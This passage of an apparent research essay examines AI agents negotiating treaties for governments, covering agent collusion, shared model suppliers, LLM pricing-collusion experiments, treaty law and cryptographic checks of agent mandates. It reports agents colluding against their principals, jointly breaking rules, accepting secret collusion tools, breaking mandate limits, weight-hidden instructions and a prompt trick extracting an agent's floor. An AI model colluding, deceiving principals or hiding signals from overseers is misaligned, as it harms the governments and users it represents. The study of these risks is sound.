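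The main theorem limits how far the principals can fall below their best joint result, and the limit tightens as alignment and capability improve. In simulations with small random games, the principals' results improved as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. But because the theorem only limits the loss, better cooperation can still hurt the principals in particular cases. Collusion, which combines poor control with good cooperation, is one such case. If developers trained both treaty agents to value only a signature, then the better the agents worked together, the faster they would drop the inspections and the advance payment.

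The framework judges alignment by comparing an agent's preferences with its principal's preferences, not with its mandate. A hawkish agent therefore counts as misaligned even when it wins exactly what its government hoped for, and two agents that drop their floors for an even split may count as better aligned than two that obey their mandates.

Sourbut and colleagues don't examine how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, the starting question of strategic delegation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a game in which principals select AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal can shape an AI agent's preferences more freely than a person's, and warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. Agents that dropped their principals' minimum terms when those terms were incompatible would preserve some of the surplus, but they would be disobeying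 their principals.

### One supplier on both sides

A and B may buy their agents from the same company. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setting where a few suppliers of language models each advise many clients, who then meet at random and play a game. Each supplier wants the highest total payoff for its own clients, and the clients do as it advises.

In one example the clients play a prisoners' dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Players who decide for themselves all defect. But suppose one supplier advises 90% of the players in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. The large supplier's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best by telling them all to cooperate. The small supplier's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it tells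 them to defect. The large supplier's clients do worse than the small supplier's, averaging −2.3 compared with −0.4, but both groups do better than the −4 they would get by deciding for themselves.

Size isn't always a handicap. In a game that rewards whoever sides with the majority, the large supplier's clients do better.

In a game played once, shared advice changes the possible equilibria only if some supplier advises more than one role in the same interaction. If A's agent comes from one company and B's from another, the number of other governments each company serves doesn't change the equilibria. When the game is repeated, the suppliers can sustain a much wider range of outcomes, including cooperation between rivals. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient suppliers can approximately sustain any achievable outcome that gives each supplier more than the lowest payoff the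 others could force on it. The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes they would reach.

A supplier that advised both A and B and cared only about their total would want a treaty no matter how they divided the 10, so it would have both agents ignore their floors. It could also undo the damage done when both countries choose tough agents. In Segendorff's example of strong delegation, such a supplier would have both countries contribute 0.9, as they would if the governments bargained in person.

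A higher total can also leave one side worse off. Suppose the countries can't compensate each other and must choose between a treaty worth 5 to each and one worth 2 to A and 9 to B. The supplier would choose the second because its total is higher, though A would get 2 instead of 5.

The supplier may also have its own interests. If B's whole civil service pays for the supplier's models while A has only a small contract, the supplier would profit from pleasing B. If it acted on that incentive, A's agent would work against A's interests while B's agent did its job. This is closer to bribery than to collusion, and treaty law already has a rule about representatives corrupted by another state. A supplier might also favour treaties that are easy to reach, because a failed negotiation is bad publicity, or give way to pressure from its home government.

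A supplier of AI models can influence the result of a negotiation without intervening in the talks. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, used records of bargaining between 13 language models to work out which ones two principals would choose. When they limited both principals to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, the combined payoff rose by about 11%. With that version included, there was also an equilibrium with a lower combined payoff than under free choice. Vouchers for principals who followed a joint recommendation raised the combined payoff by about 30%. If a government's agents run on a supplier's platform, the list of available models, or a discount on one of them, could therefore affect the terms the government gets.

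Shaki and colleagues call their work theoretical and acknowledge that developers today typically optimise models to satisfy each user separately. Two governments that buy the same model therefore have similar agents, but no common strategist directs them. The similarity may still matter. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with, and models from the same family matched more often. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models went along with a majority in 17.4% of cases when it consisted of AI systems rather than people, and in 13.3% when they didn't know who was in it. A majority from the model's own family had a similar effect (16.4%), but that effect could be due to chance.

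### Coordination without an agreement

The best evidence that AI agents coordinate without communicating comes from pricing. Suppose several sellers offer similar products and each resets its price every period. A seller that undercuts the others gains customers for a while, but it may start a price war that leaves them all worse off. If every seller expects this, prices can stay high without any agreement.

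In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 play a game of this kind. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but didn't know how demand worked, and their instructions set how far ahead to look. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones stayed close to it. The figure fell to 10% when only one agent was patient, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. Three patient sellers reached 36%, but five reached only 3%. When a model with 32 billion parameters was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, they still reached 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, an instruction to avoid collusion had an effect.

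Differences in patience and data weakened coordination, but a difference in model size did not. Using models from different suppliers doesn't reliably prevent coordination either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a four-seller market with 11 combinations of cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, 20 times each for 200 periods. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted even higher than a monopolist's. Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than single-model markets. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than pairs from different suppliers.

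How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of rival prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competition when they faced each other.

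Ordinary software can have the same effect outside the laboratory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

Most of this is not collusion by the definition used here, because the sellers' agents were instructed to maximise profit, and high prices served the sellers at their customers' expense. The agents in Lee's mixed markets came closer to harming a principal. Gemini set the highest prices, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. The sellers using Gemini therefore earned the least of the three groups whose models sustained high prices, although Gemini did the most to keep prices up.

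*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents set higher prices after the researchers added worries about a price war to their reasoning. Similar worries about deadlock might lead an agent in treaty talks to lower the minimum terms it would accept.

Agents might also coordinate through hidden messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this covert collusion from open and tacit collusion, and cites evidence that language models can develop the private signals it would need. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered twelve models a secret way to work together against other participants, and told them the advantage was unfair, to see when they would accept. Both papers concern what agents can or will do when someone gives them the opportunity.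 Neither is evidence that agents in treaty talks would secretly work against their own governments.

### Agents whose principals want different things

Sellers share an interest in keeping prices high, but two negotiating governments want partly opposite things. When they divide a fixed sum, whatever one government's agent gives away goes to the other government. The agents can hurt both governments only if something else is at stake, such as inspections, delay or the size of the cuts.

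*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) gives a first indication of how AI agents behave when they act for both sides of a market. Sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and buyers valued it at $100. Sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, but those run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with the buyers more often than those run by GPT-4.1. Any price between $80 and $100 left both sides with a gain, so these compromises stayed within both sides' limits, but they would have disappointed a seller who wanted a tough agent.

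Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to showing agents that ignore hawkish mandates. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings for them, with no chance to intervene. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version that counted. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents rather than from the request for aggression. These results don't require an understanding between the agents, because a single model that gave little weight to tone would produce them too.

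Hawkish instructions can also backfire. Aharon and colleagues had OpenAI's freely downloadable models play a game against the recorded choices of human players. In the game, two players simultaneously divide up a set of disks, and if both claim the same disk, each receives a penalty of 20% of its value. When told to be greedy, the larger model's average score fell from 28.5 points to 27.3, and the smaller model's fell from 28.5 to 25.3. An agent that toned down the instruction to be greedy would have served its principal better.

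Agents can also drift towards the other side during long talks. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested a small Qwen model in group bargaining, where some agents had to push a number up and the others had to push it down. Even when trained to keep to their roles, agents often began to break them at a faster rate from about the third round. In some rounds, the agents that broke their roles outnumbered the smaller group, so they included members of the majority as well as any minority members who gave in.

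Unattended agents may bargain less hard. Pan and colleagues found that agents got more when their users took part. They also tested users who gave guidance at the start and then left every decision to the agent. This raised the payout by 7.0%, about half as much as taking part throughout. Full participation helped most in games over a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The two unattended agents had therefore not been shortchanging both principals, but a government that left its agent alone could do worse against one that took part.

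The nearest evidence of two agents jointly breaking a rule comes from a task without bargaining. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approving the work anyway. After pairs had begun to break the rule, Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped. They still approved work in breach of the rule in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds, depending on the model. When a fresh agent replaced one partner, the remaining agent often went on breaking the rule alone. A state that rehearsed its agent against a strict counterpart could therefore mistake a habit formed through collusion for a fault that the agent developed by itself.

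Two agents cannot both get at least 6 from a surplus of 10, and developers who reward agents for closing deals might teach them to ignore such minimums. But both of Cahyono's agents worked for the same operator. The agents in the Yale-led negotiations had opposed principals, and when no price suited both sides, some sellers accepted less than their minimum price. Any deal in those cases had to hurt one side, so one agent's weak bargaining is enough to explain it.

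None of these experiments gave two agents incompatible floors when both principals would have accepted an even split. A researcher could run that test, then repeat it with one agent replaced by a counterpart that never gives way. If the remaining agent went below its floor only when its partner did too, the two would be settling jointly. If it also accepted 4 from the strict counterpart, it would just be failing to keep to its mandate.

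## How an agent's mandate could be checked

A ministry can test its own agent as often as it likes, but the other government knows only what the ministry tells it. Suppose state A says that its agent has authority to settle, that the agent may not accept less than 6, that it is a well-known model running on the instructions in an attached file, and that no minister will overrule it. State B would want to check each claim separately, because A could prove that the agent speaks for it and still lie about the minimum, or publish the real minimum and lower it on the last night of the talks.

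Treaty law deals with the agent's authority and, to a small extent, with its limits. Cryptography and special chips can add evidence about those limits and about the agent's software. Nothing available in 2026 gives state B much proof that state A's ministers will stay out of the negotiation.

### What treaty law already covers

The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states agreed in 1969. Under Article 7, a person can act for a state by producing *full powers*, a document in which the state's competent authority names who may negotiate, settle the text or consent to be bound. The document isn't needed if the states' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to do without it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, listed the officials who can act without one in *ILC's 1966 Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*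 (1967). Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can take every step in making a treaty, while ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they serve.

Article 7 refers to persons, and an AI system is not legally a person. A's ministry could instead give full powers to an official and treat the agent as that official's instrument. B would then check the official's document, and the official would be responsible for whatever the agent sent. The two governments could also agree beforehand that a digitally signed acceptance from an agent binds its state, since Article 11 lets states choose how to express consent.

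B should check that A's agent has authority before making its best offer. Under Article 8, an agreement to a treaty by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority only from Norway. That did no harm, because both countries later ratified it. But if A's AI agent lacked proper authority, A could confirm the deal only if it liked the terms, and B would already have shown how far it would go.

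Suppose A authorizes its agent to bind it to a treaty, but only for 6 or more, and the agent accepts 5. Under Article 47, A can use that limit to escape the treaty only if it told B about the limit before the agent accepted. Notifying B therefore protects A against an agent that breaks its limits, as some models in Liu's tests did in up to a quarter of negotiations. It doesn't commit A to rejecting anything below 6, because only A can object, and A may decide that 5 is good enough. Notification also shows B how little B needs to offer. If the treaty still needs ratification, A can refuse to ratify it and has less need of Article 47.

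Article 50 lets a state withdraw its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by directly or indirectly corrupting the first state's representative. An AI agent can't take a bribe, but a payment from B to the company that supplies A's agent might count as indirect corruption. A disguised instruction that makes A's agent reveal its limit, like the one in the MIT competition, looks more like fraud, which Article 49 covers. B would probably reply that A chose an agent that was easy to trick.

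If two agents drop their mandates without prompting from their governments, Article 50 applies only if state B is responsible for what its agent did. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes building agents that obey the text of a treaty, examines when a state is responsible for such agents and acknowledges that legal hurdles remain.

### Signing the mandate

A *digital signature* can show that a government issued a particular mandate. A's ministry creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to B, ideally by hand through its embassy. The ministry's software reduces the mandate to a short fingerprint, or *hash*, which changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. B checks the signature with the public key, and the check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed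 that exact text.

Digital signatures are a mature technology, and states already accept them from each other. The chip in a biometric passport carries the issuing country's digital signature, and machines at the border check it.

A signature proves that A approved the text, but not that A's agent received it. The ministry could sign a mandate with a floor of 6 to show B, then load one with a floor of 3 into the agent. A public log of mandates would stop A from showing different versions to B and C, but it wouldn't reveal a version that A never showed anyone.

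A can also publish only the hash and reveal the mandate after the talks. A would first add a long random number to the text, because otherwise B could hash every likely floor until one matched. B learns nothing in advance, but A can't later claim to have signed different orders. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements based on commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards. Verifying a tough mandate after the talks is too late to improve B's offer in them, but it could make A's next claim about a floor more believable.

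### Proving which software is running

Some chips can report what they have loaded, which is called *remote attestation*. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. When A's server starts the agent, the chip computes hashes of the program, the instructions and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). B sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number shows B that the report is fresh, and the certificate shows that the report came from a genuine chip.

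B then knows that the chip loaded files with those hashes, but it also has to know what the files contain. B can compare the instructions with the text A published. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret, so the developer or an inspector trusted by both governments would have to vouch for the weights.

Secret side instructions are harder to exclude. If the agent can read new documents during the talks, a briefing paper can instruct it simply by mentioning that the minister would be happy with 4, even though the original file hasn't changed. The program could accept only documents that B can also see, but then A's diplomats couldn't give the agent confidential advice. Training can also hide an instruction in the weights, so that a harmless-looking phrase makes the agent tough, and checking the hashes wouldn't reveal this because they would still match.

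Even without any trick, instructions leave much of an agent's behaviour open. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't specify in advance everything the agent should do. They also cite research that disputes whether language models have stable preferences a user can steer. So B might know every word of A's instructions and still not know how long A's agent will hold out.

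A can largely avoid this difficulty for a floor, because a few lines of ordinary code can block any acceptance below 6, whatever the model writes, and B can verify those lines. There is no equally simple test for patience or willingness to risk failure. A could let B run thousands of trial negotiations against an exact copy of the agent, but B would learn how to beat the agent.

Chips with this feature are on sale, and cloud companies rent them out. The chips mainly protect customers from whoever operates the computers. In treaty talks, the operator might be A's own ministry, whose engineers could open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from a computer with recent Intel or AMD processors. With such a key, an operator can forge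 reports. B should therefore give little weight to a report from a machine that A controls. A report from a guarded server in a third country would be better evidence, though B would have to trust the guards.

### Proving a limit without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose A's agent has a floor of 4.5, and A wants B to know only that the floor is no higher than 5. A publishes the number in a mathematically sealed form, so that B can't read it and A can't change it. In one method, A then splits the number into binary digits, seals each digit, and proves that every sealed digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the original number. The number of digits limits how large the number can be, so B can be sure of the upper limit. B learns that A's agent is allowed to accept an even split, but not that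 it is allowed to accept less.

These proofs suit a moderate mandate better than a tough one. A high floor improves A's terms only if B knows how much B has to offer. If A proved that its floor was at least 6 when it was 6.5, B might offer 6, which A's agent would reject, and the treaty would be lost.

With related methods, two governments could enter their floors into a joint calculation that reveals only whether the floors are compatible. If both had floors of 6, they would discover the clash weeks before the deadline instead of on the last night. But the calculation uses whatever numbers they enter, and no cryptographic proof can show that A's number is the true reservation value its ministers have in mind. Each side still has a reason to exaggerate, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about failed trades still applies.

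Proofs about a single number are well established, and the cryptocurrency Monero has used them for ordinary payments since 2017. Proving that a particular language model wrote a particular message is much slower. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Diplomats might accept that wait for a formal offer, but the proof would still not rule out a hidden instruction in the model's weights.

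### Keeping ministers out

A's foreign minister can conclude a treaty with B without using the agent, and inspecting the agent cannot rule this out. A can make bypassing the agent expensive, but not impossible. Suppose A deposits 5.5 with a bank in a third country, which must give the money away if A signs any treaty worth less than 6 to A. Like a large enough audience cost, the deposit makes an even split worse for A than no treaty, so B should offer 6 if it can read the deposit contract.

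The two governments could still get round the deposit by signing a treaty that gives A 6 and having A buy something worthless from B for 1 the following month. Both would prefer this to losing the treaty, so B might hold out for it. If B had made a similar deposit, the two deposits would make a deadlock harder to escape.

### Verification and conditional mandates

Better checks can encourage states to choose tough agents, because B may raise its offer in response to a floor it can verify, but not in response to a hidden one like Katz's. In the selection game at *p* = 0.2, for example, if only one government can prove it has appointed a tough agent, it gets 7 instead of the 4 it would otherwise expect. A country with better chips or more trusted inspectors could gain this advantage over a neighbour without them.

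The same checks allow a mandate to depend on the other side's mandate. Suppose a government can instruct its agent to be moderate if the other agent's mandate is the same as its own, and tough otherwise. The table adds this option to the selection game at *p* = 0.7, with A's payoff first.

| | B moderate | B tough | B conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate | 5, 5 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| A tough | 7, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
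| A conditional | 7, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

If B has the conditional mandate, A gets 5 by adopting it too. A tough agent would get A only 3.5 and a moderate one 3, so neither government gains by switching to another mandate. At this value of *p*, the conditional mandate also does at least as well for A as a tough one, whatever B chooses.

An imperfect check can be enough to deter cheating. If A secretly runs a tough agent, it gets 7 if B's check misses this and 3.5 if the check exposes it. Cheating therefore leaves A worse off as long as B catches it more than 57% of the time. At *p* = 0.9, where two tough agents usually reach a deal, that threshold is 80%. B also has to keep checking, because A could swap agents after the mandates have matched.

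### Contracts and programs that respond to each other

Economists proved that public contracts could support cooperation before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied principals who appoint agents under contracts that everyone can see. They showed that any *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse, can become the game's only equilibrium in which each choice is still in the player's interest when the time comes to make it.

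Such a contract could work for the firms in the Berlin experiment. In theory, two ordinary managers produce 20 units each, and their owners earn 400 each. If the managers produced 15 units each, the owners would earn 450 each. Suppose both owners publicly promise their managers a bonus only if the owner's earnings reach 450. Both managers can earn the bonus only if each produces 15. If one owner instead appoints a manager who maximises profit, the other manager can still reach 450 by producing 30. The profit-maximiser's best response is then to produce 15, which earns its owner only 225.

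Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, replaced the contracts with computer programs that can read each other. In his version of the prisoners' dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation. The programs only have to compare their texts, not predict what the other will do.

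The condition must refer to the other side's mandate, not its behaviour. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Conditions on behaviour can also leave the outcome undecided. If two agents each have orders to be moderate only if the other is, both could be moderate or both tough without breaking their orders.

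In a model that avoids this problem, each spouse in a divorce hires either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each lawyer knows the other's type. Both spouses do best to hire a flexible lawyer, and they cooperate even though they could have represented themselves.

Tennenholtz's rule is fragile because it works only if the two texts are identical. If A writes its mandate in French and B writes the same mandate in Polish, both agents turn tough. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. These programs are more robust, but in treaty talks A would have to give B's agent a working copy of its own agent. The two governments could more easily agree on a common text in one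 language and have both agents compare their mandates with it.

### Which bargain the mandates should contain

A larger difficulty is that, by Tennenholtz's second theorem, conditional programs can support any achievable outcome of any game, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. Each program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for any player that submits a different program.

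In the selection game at *p* = 0.7, if a shared mandate makes B's agent always moderate and A's agent tough three times out of four, A averages 6.5 and B 3.5. B can't gain by refusing the mandate, because A's agent would then always be tough, and a government can get at most 3.5 against a tough agent. A mandate with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as are many in between. If A submits the version that favours A and B submits the version that favours B, the texts differ, both agents are tough, and each government expects 3.5.

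The governments are now bargaining over mandates instead of the treaty. An even split looks obvious only because the two countries in the example are identical. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that the players may not agree on what would happen without a joint commitment. If each government expects the other to give way, neither will see an even split as an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim that it expects this even if it doesn't.

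### Improvements that don't require agreement on the split

Two governments may still be able to agree to make failure less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, look for joint instructions that leave neither side worse off, however their delegates would otherwise have played.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it with an army or hold back. If both demand it, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The countries' parliaments can't predict what their delegates will do, but they can jointly tell them to send only political leaders, without armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. Without armies, a clash is actually worth 1 to each.

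Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the delegates should play the new game as they would have played the old one, because the two have the same structure. Whichever country would have got the desert still gets it, and a harmless dispute replaces any war. For instance, if each delegate demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would follow in one case in 16, and replacing it with a harmless dispute would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know those odds, but each must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise, either country could send its army against an undefended neighbour.

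A treaty version would let the agents bargain as they do now but replace a deadlock with an outcome better for both sides. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, calls this renegotiation. The programs first work out what their ordinary strategies would produce, and change the result only if both sides could do better. Under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well as if it had given in completely, so two governments with floors of 6 would each get at least 4.

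A fallback treaty could lead governments to appoint tougher agents, because it makes deadlock less harmful. In the selection game at *p* = 0.5, each government appoints a tough agent 80% of the time and expects a payoff of 3.4. Suppose both now promise to sign a smaller treaty, worth 1.5 to each, whenever two tough agents deadlock. Against a tough agent, a government then gets 3.25 on average if it appoints a tough agent and 3 if it appoints a moderate one. Both governments therefore always appoint tough agents, and each expects 3.25, which is less than the 3.4 it expected without the fallback.

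The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has considered two tests to guard against this. In the first, a government could require that the other side's demands be the same whether or not that government joins the scheme. But an agent could pass by always demanding 60%, even if its own government would have chosen 50% had it known there would be no fallback. The second, stricter test would exclude that agent because the fallback influenced its government's choice. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter test is necessary, and it would be hard to apply, because neither a signature nor a chip can show what a government would have done in other circumstances.

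Even safe improvements can be hard to choose between. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could bargain over the money.

They also propose selling an investor the right to the surplus that a deadlock would otherwise destroy. In the treaty example, two governments with tough agents would agree in advance to sign the treaty even after a deadlock, and to pay the whole surplus of 10 to the investor. Each government would still end up with 0 after a deadlock, so the agents would have no reason to bargain differently. At *p* = 0.7, the investor's claim is worth 3 before the talks. If the governments sell it for that amount and split the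 money evenly, each one's expected payoff rises from 3.5 to 5. But a minister who had to explain to parliament why a bank was getting 10 billion euros a year would be under strong pressure to break the agreement.

### The pull to commit first

Conditional mandates work only if governments don't lock in unconditional ones first. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that two AI systems could make incompatible commitments, like Schelling's buyer and seller. Each could bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before it can verify what the other has done. Faster verification makes this less likely, but it also gives an advantage to whoever commits first, because the other side sees the demand in time to give way.

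Most of the theory assumes that the players choose their programs at the same time and correctly anticipate each other. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops both assumptions. In the model, before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to part of a strategy, look for information about the other's commitments, or wait and prepare. An agent's strategy can depend on the other's. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

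An agent in this model can also avoid learning what the other has committed to. If A can't yet make the conditional commitment it wants, B may try to commit to a large demand first, but only if B expects A to see the demand and react. A can remove that incentive by closing the channel through which it would learn of B's commitment. B can do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. The model leaves out reputation and private information, which matter a lot between governments.

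Two governments could reduce the advantage of moving first by exchanging sealed mandates. Each would publish a hash of its mandate by an agreed hour and reveal the text only after receiving the other's hash. Neither could then change its mandate after seeing the other's, although their agents could still compare the two. But a government that expected to move first would have no reason to accept this procedure.

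A mediator could make a particular conditional mandate more attractive. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two parties that prefer different message formats but whose agents need to use the same one. A mediator recommends a format and promises to compensate either party if it adopts that format and the other does not. Both then adopt it, so the mediator never has to pay.

At *p* = 0.7, a mediator could recommend the mandate that leads to an even split and promise a payment of slightly more than 3 to any government that adopted it when the other did not. That government would get 3.5 from the talks, so its total would exceed the 6.5 it could get from the best alternative mandate. Each government would therefore do best to adopt the recommended mandate, whatever it expected the other to do. The mediator would still have to verify both mandates, and both governments would have to believe that it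 could afford to pay.
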